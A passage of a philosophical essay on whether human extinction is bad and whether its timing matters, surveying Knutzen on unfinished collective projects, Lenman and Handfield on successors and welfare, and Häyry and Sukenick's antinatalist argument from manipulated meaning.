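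Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of getting it done. It makes sense to want people to go on making art, but art as a whole has no point at which it is finished. Science does have a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it. Knutzen compares this to a relay race that lasts for many lifetimes. The early runners share in the win even though they die before their team finishes, but nobody wins if the race stops halfway.

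The goal has to be worth reaching for its own sake, since there is no reason to finish a worthless task just because someone started it. Knutzen also excludes justice as a reason for continuing, because although we ought to make any future society just, this gives us no reason to ensure that there is one. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might give us a reason to continue.

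Knutzen thinks the value of finishing goes beyond welfare. He compares a longer future of cultural stagnation with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the longer future contains more total welfare. He thinks the shorter one would be more meaningful and that this is some reason to prefer it.

Knutzen raises an awkward objection to his own view. Suppose people around the world hold up lights that form a beautiful pattern when seen from space, but nobody will ever see it from there and nobody enjoys taking part. The exercise is pointless, and a long sequence of discoveries might seem just as pointless if it doesn't improve anyone's life. He answers that science is organised around something truly worth having, and that people can take part in it, understand it and care about it.

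This answer is less secure in a world where people have stopped caring. Knutzen suggests that a collective project may need enough of its participants, though not all, to find it meaningful. If the last generation had no curiosity about physics, making its members finish the work would be a little like making them hold up the lights. But their boredom might be temporary. A person can be bored for a year without her life losing its meaning, and later generations could have taken up the work again if humanity had not ended.

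On this view, therefore, contentment matters less than what people do with the time they have left. Knutzen accepts that if humanity had no valuable tasks left to finish, extinction would not be bad in this respect. A last generation that spent its decades working on the great open questions would leave less undone than an equally happy one that spent them in virtual worlds.

The slow path to extinction gives people several more centuries, but they would do most of their remaining work in the first few generations. If the number of scientists halved in every generation, all later generations together would have only as many scientists as the present one, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1.

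AI systems might finish humanity's business instead. Knutzen describes future human beings carrying the baton, so he might not count this as completing it. Handfield, who also cares about shared projects, thinks discoveries made independently by aliens would add nothing to our lives. But he says successors needn't belong to our species, provided there is cultural continuity between their achievements and ours. AI systems that had learned their physics from us would have much more continuity with us than aliens would. If they felt and understood nothing, though, it would be odd to say that anyone had come to understand nature.

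Knutzen says only that unfinished business is one of the bad features of extinction, and leaves open how to weigh it against welfare. A desire to complete physics would not justify much suffering, but a contented last generation could still be wrong to dismiss it as a reason for regret.

### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will eventually go extinct. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before it becomes a red giant in about five billion years, and even people who escaped to other stars would one day run out of energy. So the alternative to extinction soon is extinction later. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity ends.

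Lenman doesn't think people are foolish to mind the prospect of imminent extinction. Handfield reports that he compares it to discovering that you can't have the children you had been hoping for. People want successors who will carry on what they have begun, and this is a reasonable wish for a particular generation to have, but some generation will have to go without. Lenman rejects the thought that humanity would have died young if it died out tomorrow. He argues that a species has no natural lifespan, so calling the present its childhood means only that many years happened to follow.

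Handfield compares two imaginary histories. In one, a population the size of New York's lasts for a short time. In the other, a population the size of Swindon's lasts for much longer. Both histories contain the same number of people, with equally good lives, and Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer one. This is persuasive, but it depends on keeping the number of lives the same. In practice, a later ending usually means that more people get to live, and anyone who thinks those additional lives add value will think the date matters for that reason.

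Lenman's verdict on extinction changes almost completely if people welcome it. If the only thing wrong with extinction now is that it would disappoint people who want successors, nothing is wrong with it once nobody wants them. He also thinks it would be wrong to satisfy the wish for successors by creating many people who we know will suffer.

Handfield also doubts that other achievements give us much reason to delay extinction. He imagines that a meteorite will destroy humanity and its art, but that we could preserve the contents of the Uffizi Gallery for a while after everyone had died. He can't believe this would be worth even one painful kick in the shins. He is more open to the idea that the peak of human achievement matters, but that would give us no reason to continue after reaching it, and might even give us a reason to stop. The philosopher Thomas Hurka makes a similar point about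 Muhammad Ali, whose career many people think would have been better without his last two fights.

For Handfield, the most powerful reason to put off extinction is what it would do to people living near the end. He uses a simple model in which the wellbeing of generation *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*).

Here *p*ᵢ stands for the private goods a generation produces and enjoys itself, *s*ᵢ(*n*) for the shared goods it gets from later generations carrying on its projects, and *n* for the total number of generations. If later people carry on a generation's projects, *s*ᵢ rises with *n*, so having successors makes that generation better off. Shared goods can also be negative, for instance if later people destroy what their ancestors built.

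Because of this, a generation's own reasons can conflict with impartial ones. Near the end of the habitable universe, people may badly want successors even though every later life would be wretched. Handfield thinks it would then be better, impartially, for humanity to end, but only if there is no realistic prospect of recovery. Ten or twenty hard generations wouldn't be enough to make extinction better, because good ones might follow.

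Engineered contentment would change which generations face this conflict. In an invented example, people who want successors have 60 units of private goods, plus 20 units of shared goods if they have successors. Contented people have 80 units of private goods without children and 70 with them, and they no longer gain anything from what later generations do.

| Later lives | Present generation | Its welfare if it is the last | Its welfare with successors | Successors' welfare | Is there a conflict? |
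|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wretched | Wants successors | 60 | 80 | −50 | Yes |
| Wretched | Content to be last | 80 | 70 | −50 | No, both kinds of reason favour ending |
| Good | Wants successors | 60 | 80 | 60 | No, both favour continuing |
| Good | Content to be last | 80 | 70 | 60 | Yes |

Making people content to be last could be a kindness if later lives would be wretched, because it would spare them the loss of their projects and make it easier to do the right thing. If later lives would be good, the same change would give people a reason of their own to stop, which would conflict with the impartial reasons to continue.

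Handfield considers conflicts of this second sort but finds them less plausible. He thinks they could arise if people expected their descendants to replace everything they cherish with practices they hate. Preference shaping is a simpler way to produce such a conflict, because it doesn't require people to hate the future. They only need something more enjoyable to do than provide for it.

These verdicts rely on Handfield's assumption that good lives are worth adding. He makes it partly for the sake of argument, to show that extinction needn't be a catastrophe even on theories that favour a long future. On a more pessimistic theory, the right time to end might already have come. Handfield expects that when it does come, people will be reluctant to admit it because they will want successors so much. A contented generation could have the opposite bias and decide too readily that humanity has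 gone on long enough.

### A case for stopping now

In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024), the philosopher Matti Häyry and the podcaster Amanda Sukenick defend antinatalism, which they describe as the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction. They accept that humanity would die out if everyone acted on this view, and they argue that a voluntary extinction shouldn't trouble us very much.

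Häyry and Sukenick base their case against having children on an argument about meaning. Life involves hardship, which people can bear more easily if they believe it serves some purpose. Häyry and Sukenick see no cosmic purpose, but they grant that having children gives many people's lives meaning. They claim that it does so only because adults teach children to see parenthood that way before the children are old enough to form their own goals. They consider this manipulative and conclude that parents morally corrupt themselves by having children. They don't rely on the more usual arguments. They find it unconvincing that every life is bad, they call the argument from an asymmetry between good and bad incomprehensible, and they think the argument that nobody consents to being born is too complicated to move people.

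Häyry and Sukenick trace such doubts back to ancient Greece. In one story, King Midas asks Silenus, the companion of the wine god, what is best for human beings, and Silenus replies that it is best not to be born. Democritus, who taught that the world is made of atoms, saw many dangers and few advantages in having children. He suggested that anyone who needed a child should get one from a friend, because they could then choose the child. Häyry and Sukenick acknowledge that this was advice about avoiding risk, and that he was happy for other people to keep having children.

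Häyry and Sukenick's argument from meaning has a gap. People find meaning in friendship, work and music as well as in parenthood, and childless people often have meaningful lives. Parents also can't avoid influencing young children, but most, like the grandmother who praised motherhood, leave a child able to question what she has learned. Häyry and Sukenick say their conclusions are for people who find the premises plausible.

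Someone who finds them plausible should still be wary of a contented extinction brought about by AI. If it is wrong for parents to give children a love of family life before the children can judge it, it is also wrong for a company to give them a love of AI companions that leaves no room for family life. The argument supports an ending that people reach by thinking for themselves. But negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, could welcome a painless ending however people had come to accept it.

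Häyry and Sukenick could reply that parents manipulate a new generation every thirty years or so, whereas a company would need to manipulate children only until the last one had grown up. That reply would excuse deceiving some children to spare others, even though Häyry and Sukenick criticized parents for shaping children's minds for a purpose the children never chose.
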